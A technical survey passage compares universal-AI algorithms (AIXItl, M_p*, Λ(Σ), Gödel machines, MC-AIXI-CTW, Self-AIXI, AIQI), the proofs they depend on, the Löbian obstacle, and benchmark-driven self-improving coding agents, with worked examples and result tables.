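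AI models can perform much worse when their environment doesn't wait for them to finish calculating. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 web and game tasks, such as bidding in an auction or steering a snake towards apples. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused during their calculations. When it kept running, Claude completed 14% and Gemini 24%.

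To separate deliberation from hardware speed, Tang and colleagues also advanced the environment by one second for every 64 tokens (pieces of text) a model generated. This is close to counting the steps of a Turing machine. Under this rule, the two models completed 30% and 34%. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the environment waited, but had mixed effects when it kept running.

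Responding faster does not always help, however. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) illustrates this with *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road. An agent that plans at length acts too late, while one that responds within each time step does not look far enough ahead and collides with a car.

The choice of framework therefore depends on whether the environment waits and whether late answers are still useful.

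| Situation | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or predicting the rest of a stored text | Asynchronous, because nothing changes during the calculation |
| Finding the rule behind a recorded signal with time stamps | Synchronous, with the time stamps as clock signals |
| Adjusting a slow process once an hour | A fixed time per cycle, as in AIXItl |
| Bidding in an auction, driving or playing a video game | A real-time model in which the value of an action depends on its timing |

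Of these situations, the recorded signal suits Zimmermann and Cremers's theorem best. The delays are part of the evidence, and an explanation of the signal is useful even if the learner finds it years later. The learner can also work through the recording at its own speed, so the growing backlog does no harm.

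## What has to be proved, and what happens when no proof is found

A learner with clock signals can use n² as its time limit and needs no proofs. Without clock signals, the Σ-driven learner depends on what an axiom system can prove, as do Hutter's two algorithms, although Zimmermann and Cremers present their approach as an alternative to his. AIXItl searches through proofs before its first action, and M_p* searches for as long as it runs. The methods differ in which theorems they need and in how much they lose when a theorem has no proof or only a very long one.

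### Three kinds of theorem

AIXItl needs a proof of VA(p) for every policy p that it runs. VA(p) is the statement that, in every cycle and for every possible history, p claims no more reward than it would get under the universal mixture.

M_p* needs a theorem about each faster program p and its time bound t. Hutter writes it as

for all y: u(p, y) = u(p*, y) and u(t, y) ≥ tm(p, y).

Here u(p, y) is the output of p on input y, and tm(p, y) is the number of steps that p takes. So p must give the same output as p* and keep to its time bound on every input, even though M_p* only has to find the answer for one input.

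Λ(Σ) needs only a proof that some function f is total, and the same proof serves every program that runs within f.

Each of these statements covers infinitely many cases, so no number of successful tests can establish it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe how a finite proof can still show that a program never does something forbidden. The proof uses a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the forbidden outcome. By induction, the property holds throughout runs of any length.

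For the function 2^n, a similar induction takes a few lines. A program that doubles a number n times halts for n = 0, and if it halts for n, it also halts for n + 1. Proving VA(p) is usually much harder because it requires a lower bound on p's expected reward over all computable environments, and this reward depends on what p will do in later cycles.

### What each method loses without a proof

If VA(p) is true but has no proof, AIXItl discards p before the first cycle, however well p would have acted. If p was the only good policy within the limits, the remaining policies may be useless. AIXItl also discards p if every proof of VA(p) is longer than l_P, and raising l_P by one bit roughly doubles the setup time. A version of p with lower estimates of its own reward may have a shorter proof, but AIXItl may then choose another policy that earns less reward despite its higher estimates.

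If no proof shows that a fast program q is equivalent to p*, process A never lists q, and M_p* loses only speed. It still prints the right answer, and takes at most about four times as long as p* if it finds nothing better. If the proof exists but is long, q speeds up M_p* only on inputs that keep M_p* running until the search reaches that proof. Requiring a proof of equivalence also excludes programs that would be good enough in practice, such as one that matches p* on all inputs of up to a billion bits and fails on a longer one.

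If Σ cannot prove that a suitable bound is total, Λ(Σ) may keep suspending the only programs that predict the data and never learn to predict the sequence. Even when a proof exists, a long one can delay learning, because Λ(Σ) derives only one theorem per observed bit. If Σ lists its theorems by length of proof, a theorem with a 200-bit proof could be as late as the 10^60th in the list.

However, Λ(Σ) can often do without a particular theorem, because any larger total function works equally well. If there is no proof that some complicated bound below 2^n is total, the proof that 2^n is total can be used instead. AIXItl and M_p* have no such substitute, because they need a theorem about the exact program they would run.

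### What a false theorem would do

An axiom system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the enlarged system is still consistent.

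This system would stop Λ(Σ) permanently. Let f(n) be the result of a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and returns 1 when it finds one. The system proves that f is total, but the search never ends. As soon as the theorem about f appears, the learner tries to compute f for its guard function and waits forever. Zimmermann and Cremers therefore allow only systems whose theorems about totality are true.

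M_p* can tolerate false axioms as long as the formal system Σ is consistent and p* always halts. It runs a listed program p only after computing p's time bound as a specific number of steps. If p then exceeded that bound or printed a wrong answer, a finite calculation would show it. Σ can prove the result of any such calculation, so it would prove both the theorem about p and its negation, and so be inconsistent. Kang and Kim use the same argument to show that a consistent system never proves a program safe if some run of that program would violate the safety condition.

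If Σ is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including that a program which immediately prints 0 is equivalent to p*. M_p* may then print wrong answers on any input that takes long enough for process A to reach such a proof.

AIXItl needs more than a consistent proof system. A finite calculation cannot refute a claim that is too high, because some slow environment might still add to the expected reward. For example, an environment might give reward only after it finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and the enlarged system can prove that it gives this reward. A policy could then include the reward in its claim, pass the proof search and be chosen in every cycle. In an inconsistent system, any policy could pass, and AIXItl would follow the one with the highest claim. The limit l_P on proof length offers some protection, because a contradiction does no harm if every proof that uses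 it is too long.

| Method | Theorem it needs | If the fact is true but Σ cannot prove it | If the shortest proof has N bits | What Σ must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | VA(p), for each policy p | Never runs p | Runs p only if l_P is at least N | Its theorems about VA are true |
| M_p* | p matches p* and keeps to a time bound | Right answers, but no gain from p | Gains from p only on inputs that outlast the search | Consistency |
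| Λ(Σ) | Some function f is total | May never learn sequences that need f | May need up to about 2^N observed bits first | Its theorems about totality are true |

### What Σ cannot prove about the methods

Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with observing that Σ cannot prove M_p* equivalent to p*, although the two are equivalent. This is because the correctness of M_p* depends on the consistency of Σ. A proof in Σ that M_p* is always correct would have to rule out the false equivalences that an inconsistent system proves, and so would show that Σ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter's own argument for M_p* assumes that Σ is consistent, so nobody can carry it out inside Σ.

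The observation applies only to functions that take arbitrarily long to compute, a qualification Hutter does not mention. If p* always finishes within ten steps, M_p* prints its answer before process A has checked a single proof, and Σ can prove this.

Similarly, Σ cannot prove that its own guard function g is total. Suppose it could.

1. Σ would then also prove that the function g(n) + 1 is total.
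2. Once this theorem had appeared on the list, g(n) would be at least g(n) + 1, by the definition of g.
3. This is impossible, so Σ has no such proof.

Since Λ(Σ) computes g at every step, Σ also cannot prove that Λ(Σ) always finishes its calculations, although g is total and Λ(Σ) does finish.

AIXItl avoids this problem because its limits are fixed in advance. Its setup and each of its cycles end after a known number of steps, and Σ can prove this.

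Anyone who trusts Σ enough to use its theorems has equally good reason to believe that it is consistent and that its theorems about totality are true, so these gaps are not a reason to distrust M_p* or Λ(Σ). Adding these beliefs to Σ as axioms closes both gaps, but as with the system Σ′ described earlier, the stronger system has gaps of the same kind.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithms search for proofs about other programs, and the search procedure never changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful.

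The machine starts with an ordinary policy for acting in its environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, the rules of probability, and whatever its designer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function u, usually the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life. Time spent on proofs therefore lowers u if the machine could have used it to earn rewards.

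The searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time as in Levin search. Hutter's algorithms instead go through proofs in order of length. A short technique can produce a very long proof, for instance by using a loop to check a million similar cases. A technique can add only axioms and the results of valid inference rules, so it cannot write an invalid proof.

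A technique also proposes a program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine's software. The searcher looks for a proof of the *target theorem*:

u(run switchprog now) > u(continue with the present software).

When it finds one, the machine runs switchprog.

Continuing with the present software includes continuing the search, so the right side of the inequality also includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and gets a reward of 1 per step. A rewrite would raise this to 2 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would need another 100 steps to find a rewrite that raises the reward to 3 per step, waiting yields 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 and rewriting now yields only 2,000, so the target theorem is false. If finding the better rewrite would take 600 steps, waiting yields 600 + 1,200 = 1,800, so rewriting now is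 better.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, running a switchprog that has passed the proof search is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The value of a rewrite also includes the value of the later rewrites it leads to, so Schmidhuber needs no separate theory of how the machine gets better at improving itself.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it mostly restates the target theorem. In the second case above, a better rewrite exists, but the machine's choice still counts as globally optimal because its searcher would take too long to find the better one. The worse the initial searcher, the less a rewrite has to achieve. Consistency is also enough only if a finite calculation could settle the comparison. Otherwise, a consistent system with false axioms might approve a harmful rewrite.

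### The case against fixed proof searchers

Schmidhuber mainly objects that AIXItl and M_p* can never reduce their own overhead. He estimates that the constant factors in such methods typically far exceed 10^1000. Hutter's proof searchers are fixed, so this overhead remains even if a much better way of searching exists. A Gödel machine could discover a better searcher and switch to it.

He also objects that M_p* proves more than it needs to, because it searches for programs that are correct on every possible input even when it has to answer only one question. A Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its utility, and its designer can choose any formally defined utility function, such as worst-case reward.

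The machine can even start with AIXItl as its policy. Suppose the axioms imply that pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long setup and press the lever.

These advantages begin only with the first rewrite. Until then, the Gödel machine relies on its initial searcher, which is slower than the best proof technique by a factor of 1/P, where P is the share of search time given to that technique. For a 200-bit technique with a share of 2^(−200), the factor is about 10^60.

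### Whether the machine finds a first rewrite

To prove the target theorem, the machine needs an upper limit on the value of continuing as before, including the value of anything it might discover later. This is easy with the lever, since nothing can beat the maximum reward, and it may be easy for small changes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has no food at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should leave now without first working out the best route or its plans for the next day. In a complicated environment, though, the search for a first proof may last the machine's whole lifetime.

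Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which the Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. He replies that nobody usually knows in advance whether a provable improvement exists, and that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The second point is unconvincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove to be improvements. A Gödel machine that requires a proof could not adopt them.

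*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes the loss precise for a simple measure of success. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Confirming this may require proving that p runs forever, and no algorithm can list all the programs that do. But an algorithm can list everything that a fixed axiom system proves. The system must therefore miss infinitely many true improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, an algorithm could add those to the list and complete it, which is impossible.

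### Trusting a successor's proofs

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, creates a further difficulty. If Σ proves "if X has a proof in Σ, then X is true", then Σ already proves X. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where X is 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in Σ and wants to build a successor that does the same but finds proofs faster. To approve this plan, the agent would try to prove that any action the successor proves good is good. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Nik Weaver explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine rewriting its own code faces the same problem, because it cannot establish that the theorems it proves now are true, let alone those it will prove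 later.

The obstacle seems to affect one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples. He suggests that a Gödel machine could easily prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the reason to expect good rewrites is that each will come with a proof in Σ. For the machine to use this reason in general, Σ would have to prove that its own theorems about rewrites are true.

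It also complicates a suggestion for AIXItl that a policy could search for a proof of its current claim in each cycle and claim 0 if it finds none. Showing that the policy's code contains this check is not enough to prove VA(p), because Σ must also prove that claims with such proofs are never too high. The policy can avoid the problem by using a weaker axiom system that Σ can prove reliable.

A limit on proof length also helps. For any fixed n, Σ can prove that its own proofs of at most n bits lead only to statements that it proves, if necessary by checking them all. A policy with t steps per cycle, or a machine with a finite life, can find only proofs of limited length. But the proof that Σ gives for this may itself be too long for the machine to find in time.

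Others have proposed changes to the logic or the design. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents. In both sequences, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. Weaver also suggests that a self-modifying machine might have to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle, whereas several standard ones become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself.

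A simpler solution is to keep the proof searcher fixed and let it replace only the program that acts, so that it never has to approve a change to itself. Hutter's algorithms already avoid the problem this way, although Schmidhuber criticises them for keeping the searcher fixed.

Bill Hibbard doubts that proof deserves this central role. He argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that any proof about an environment depends on assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Schmidhuber, answering a related question, notes that the axioms can include probability theory. This lets the machine reason correctly about uncertainty, but it does not make the assumed probabilities right. Hibbard's objection is weaker against M_p* and Λ(Σ), because their theorems are only about programs and functions.

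### Better theorem provers

Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would replace the blind enumeration of proofs and bring M_p* closer to practical use. In 2026 AI systems became able to find long proofs of new theorems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. In October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts by a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim note that many of these, but not all, also come with proofs that Lean can check.

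For M_p*, such a prover could reduce the largest overhead. Suppose process A gives half its time to an AI prover and half to the old enumeration. If the prover finds a proof in 10^21 steps, the constant c_p falls to about 8 × 10^22 steps, compared with 5 × 10^66 for enumerating proofs of up to 200 bits. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would run the smaller number in less than a day. Hutter's theorem would still hold, with c_p at most about twice as large, because the enumeration continues. The other constant, d_p, stays the same unless M_p* also changes how it divides time among the listed programs, which it could do if the prover supplied only a short list.

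AIXItl would benefit less. Even l = 20, which allows only tiny policies, gives about a million of them, so proofs at $2,000 each would cost around $2 billion. AIXItl would still have to run up to 2^l policies in every cycle. If it ran only a hundred selected by the prover, the guarantee would cover only those hundred. The recent proofs concern ordinary mathematics, so they are weak evidence that useful policies have short proofs of VA(p).

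Λ(Σ) has the least to gain from a prover. A prover could put useful theorems at the top of the list, but proofs that functions such as 2^n are total are already easy to find. Moving a theorem about a fast-growing function up the list would also raise the guard and make each prediction take longer.

Some facts have no proof, such as the power of some of the predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, so no prover can help with them. Other facts have only extremely long proofs. No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, we could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every candidate up to that bound. Kang and Kim prove that any computable prover with a rule for giving up will give up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. A better prover tries candidate proofs in a different order and so proves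 more theorems in a given time.

Proof checkers can also contain errors. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a specially written program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes for September's version of Lean (2026) list three more such problems, found through adversarial testing with AI. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI reported them.

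For AIXItl or M_p*, a faulty checker is as dangerous as an inconsistent axiom system. Blind enumeration would be no safer than an AI prover, because if a short string exploits the bug, the search reaches that string before any genuine proof that is longer. A second, independent checker reduces the risk but does not remove it, because one proof can exploit different bugs in both checkers, as Lean's developers warn.

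### Benchmark tests in place of proofs

Several recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but do not search for proofs of improvement. Each consists of a language model and the code that lets it edit files and run programs. The system modifies this code and tests the result on programming tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists Gödel Agent as the first such framework based on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of all its modified descendants. It repeatedly selects an agent from the archive, has that agent change its own code, and tests the new version on a benchmark.

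Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore combines the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 6 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A scores higher on its own, but its combined result is only 11 of 40, compared with 22 of 40 for B. The Huxley-Gödel machine is therefore much more likely to modify B next. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few combined test results also get a chance.

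The system decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one. It creates a new agent only while the number of agents is at most n^0.6, where n is the number of tests so far. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. The system can therefore stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent and had the same budget of 800 tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, of which they used 60, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. SICA is another agent that edits its own code.

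| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The savings in computing time are large, but the lead over the Darwin Gödel machine on the 60 tasks is only two tasks. The evidence for the new selection rule is stronger. On these tasks, an agent's combined family results correlated at 0.78 with the best score its descendants later achieved, compared with 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage is smaller, with correlations of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41 respectively.

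After 8,000 tests, the agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 related tasks. It solved 49.0%, while SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 47.6% with the same language model, GPT-5 mini. On the 207 tasks that do not overlap with SWE-bench Verified, the two roughly matched, at 40.1% and 39.6%, a difference of one task. The initial agent had solved 34.8% of these, so the improvement carried over to new tasks.

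A theorem connects the Huxley-Gödel machine to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in an ideal case. With exact values for how good each agent's best descendant would become, a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no computing resources. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, and every step of its proof search uses computing resources. The Huxley-Gödel machine has only estimates of the descendants' values, and no theorem limits the error in those estimates.

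These systems are closer in method to Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, which undid changes to a learner's own code unless the learner's measured rate of reward had risen. In 2003 he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory because it relied on proof. Schmidhuber also co-wrote the Huxley-Gödel paper, which returns to measurement because searching for proofs can be intractable.

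Benchmark tests let a system adopt improvements that nobody can prove, but they can also lead it to accept changes that make it worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no cheating. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark but is too slow for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update raises its score by making it fast enough on one more task, but also makes it unable to solve another. After five updates it scores 5 but can solve only five of the tasks. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

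## Approximations that have been run on a computer

The systems named after the Gödel machine replace proofs with tests. Other researchers start from AIXI's definition and replace the mixture over all programs and the planning over all possible futures, neither of which a computer can carry out in full. The resulting agents don't search for proofs and learn a much narrower class of environments, but they run on ordinary machines.

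*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) argues that AIXI, as a definition of ideal behaviour, can guide the design of practical algorithms, much as the minimax principle does in decision theory. The paper's agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with context tree weighting (CTW) and plans with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Context trees in place of all programs

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting, a method for predicting bits, in 1995. Its hypotheses are small decision trees that use only the most recent bits. For example, one tree gives a single probability for the next bit if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the tree also checks the bit before that and gives a separate probability for each case.

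The probability at each leaf, or end point, of a tree is calculated from counts. After a zeros and b ones, the probability of a 1 is (b + ½) / (a + b + 1), so three zeros and a single one give 1.5/5, or 0.3. Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in Solomonoff induction. If the maximum depth is 3, the tree just described has a 5-bit code and so a weight of 2^(−5).

For example, suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the data are 01010. There are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that looks at the previous bit, and each starts with a weight of ½. The first bit serves only as context. The tree that ignores the past gives the other four bits a probability of 3/128, and the tree that looks at the previous bit gives them 18/128, so their weights are now in the ratio 1 to 6. The trees predict that the next bit is 1 with probabilities ½ and 5/6, so the mixture predicts it with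 probability 11/14, or about 79%.

With a maximum depth of 5 there are already 458,330 trees, but the method never goes through them one by one. It stores a probability P for each possible context, and after every bit it updates P for the contexts that match the recent data:

P(context) = ½ · P_leaf(context) + ½ · P(context extended by 0) · P(context extended by 1).

P_leaf is the probability of the data seen in that context if the tree stops there, and the other term covers all the trees that extend further back. At the maximum depth, P equals P_leaf. The value of P for the empty context is the exact weighted average over all trees. With a maximum depth of 5, each new bit changes only six of the stored values.

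Veness and colleagues adapted the method to agents by writing actions into the history as bits that the agent uses as context but does not predict. They also used a separate context tree for each bit of a percept.

This method is less general than Solomonoff induction. For example, a very short program prints the sequence of one 0, a 1, two 0s, a 1, three 0s, a 1, and so on, so Solomonoff induction learns it after a few errors. But once a run of 0s is longer than the trees' maximum depth, the context they use contains only 0s, which isn't enough to predict when the next 1 is due. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

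### Sampling in place of exhaustive planning

AIXI chooses each action by alternating maxima over actions with averages over percepts, for every possible future up to the horizon. In Veness and colleagues' version of tic-tac-toe, the agent has 9 actions and the encoding allows 19,683 observations, so looking nine cycles ahead would mean considering about 10^47 sequences, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW plays nearly optimally when it simulates 2,500 sequences per move.

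Each simulation has four steps:

1. Start at the present history and follow the search tree built so far, choosing an action at each point by the rule below and drawing the percepts at random from the context tree mixture.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions up to the horizon m.
4. Update the average reward of every history along the path.

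The rule in step 1 picks the action with the highest value of

V(ha) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

V(ha) is the average total reward in the simulations so far that took action a after history h. Rewards lie between α and β, so the first term is at most 1 if α is 0. T counts visits, and the constant C sets how much the agent favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through h. Action A has 90 visits and a scaled average of 0.6, and action B has 10 visits and a scaled average of 0.5. The rule gives A about 0.83 and B about 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. When time runs out, the agent performs the action with the highest average.

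During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees as if the simulated percepts were real, then undoes the changes afterwards. The agent can therefore recognise when information is worth acquiring, as AIXI does, but only if the benefit arrives within the horizon. In the tests the horizon was between 2 and 12 cycles, so Veness and colleagues also had the agent take random actions while it was learning, which AIXI does not need to do.

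### Which guarantees survive

The remaining guarantees apply to environments that the context trees can describe exactly. For any fixed policy in such an environment, the total squared error in the agent's estimates of future reward grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error shrinks to zero. The corresponding total for predictions with the universal mixture stays below a constant. The total for context trees grows logarithmically because they have to keep refining the probabilities at their leaves.

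If the agent also can never make an irreversible mistake, planning to the end of a long enough life yields an average reward close to the best possible. Veness and colleagues say their argument for this is not completely rigorous, because the result they use covers only countably many models. The agent they tested also plans at most 12 cycles ahead rather than to the end of its life, so the argument does not apply to it. The tree search converges to the best action under the mixture as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but this convergence result does not bound the error after 500 simulations.

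### How MC-AIXI-CTW performed

Veness and colleagues used a workstation of the time to test the agent on nine small problems. It came close to the best possible average reward on eight of them. The table shows the resources it needed and its average reward per cycle. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner, which compares the possible first actions and assumes random actions after that.

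| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
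| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent knew none of the rules in advance, and it sometimes learned slowly. Kuhn poker uses only three cards and two actions, but the agent needed five million cycles to approach the optimum of 1/18 per round. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem they could run.

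Tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and the right answer 85% of the time, but it works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent must stand up before it can open a door. A planner that assumes random actions after standing up will give standing up a very low value. The simpler planner's score of −0.97 suggests that it mostly listened. In six of the other seven problems, the two planners' scores differed by at most 0.03, so the learned model seems to account for most of the success. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems.

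The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Nobody knows the optimal score. Veness and colleagues did not expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because predicting them accurately would require very large trees and an impractical amount of experience.

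### Self-AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW discards most of its planning after each action and starts again in the next cycle. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that learns from its past decisions instead. Self-AIXI keeps the universal mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It updates ζ with its own actions, so ζ becomes a prediction of what the agent will do. In each cycle it picks

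a = argmax(a) Q(history, a),

where Q is the expected future reward under ξ if the agent performs a now and then acts as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only the present action. That action is at least as good as the average action ζ predicts, and ζ then learns to expect the better choice, so small improvements can accumulate.

The process can also get stuck on a worse action. Suppose turning left earns 4, while turning right leads to a room with a button that earns 10 if the agent presses it. If ζ assigns only a 30% chance to the agent pressing the button, turning right has an expected value of 3, so the agent turns left. The agent would press the button if it entered the room, but if it never enters, ζ's estimate may never be corrected. AIXI would turn right because it would plan to press the button.

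Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges on average to the best possible under ξ, given two main assumptions. The first is that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its average shortfall from the best possible reward is not much larger after the worst choice of next action than after the actions it takes. If rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle, the ratio of the two shortfalls must stay below about 1.01. They conjecture but do not prove that Self-AIXI meets the second assumption.

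*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second assumption by having Self-AIXI choose a random action with a small fixed probability. In the example, the agent then occasionally enters the room and learns that it presses the button. Because it never stops taking random actions, its reward only comes within some ε of the best possible.

With the universal mixture, Self-AIXI is as incomputable as AIXI. Catt and colleagues therefore tested the idea inside MC-AIXI-CTW, with 500 simulations per action for both agents. The original agent takes random actions in step 3 of a simulation, and the new one takes the actions that a context tree model of its own choices predicts. These are the average rewards over the last 2,000 of 10,000 cycles:

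| Problem | MC-AIXI-CTW | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues count the last three as clear advantages and the first two as ties. (The poker rewards are evidently on a different scale from the earlier ones.) They ran each agent only once per problem, so luck may explain part of the gap. The self-predicting agent still uses tree search, so the results are evidence that better simulations help, but they do not test an agent that plans only one step ahead. In 2010, Veness and colleagues had already tried using learned actions in the simulations and found a similar improvement in the cheese maze.

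### AIQI

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no model of the environment at all. It applies induction directly to its *return*, the total reward it will receive over the next H cycles, with later rewards counting less:

R = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁).

AIQI rounds each return down to a multiple of 1/M. For example, if γ = 0.5, H = 2 and the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the return is 0.55, which rounds down to 0.5 when M = 4. AIQI then predicts the return that would follow each possible action. With probability 1 − τ, it performs the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it acts at random.

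A return is known only after H cycles, so AIQI cannot write every return into its history immediately. It uses N predictors that take turns, where N is at least H. Each predictor inserts a return into its own copy of the history once every N cycles, so the earlier returns it needs are always available when its turn comes.

Kim and Lee prove that for every ε > 0, AIQI has settings for which, with probability 1, its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible from its current history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their conditions require an M of at least 10,000, a return over H = 917 cycles, at least 1,307 predictors, and a random choice in at most one cycle in 10,000. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had earlier shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, has this property for an ε below ¼.

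The theorem measures optimality from the agent's current history, so if a random action destroys its only source of reward, doing nothing afterwards counts as optimal. The theorem also does not establish how long AIQI takes to reach this level.

Its central assumption, called a *grain of truth*, is that the mixture of predictors contains the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with reflective oracles, the randomized devices that Kusum also uses, so the universal version of AIQI is not computable.

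AIQI also depends on learning from its own behaviour. Suppose one action earns a safe reward of 0.3, while another starts a sequence that earns 1 if completed. If AIQI learns from another agent that completes the sequence only 15% of the time, it predicts a return of 0.15 for starting and chooses the safe action. AIXI can learn optimal behaviour from another agent's history whenever some policy can. Kim and Lee use a case similar to the one above to prove that AIQI lacks this ability.

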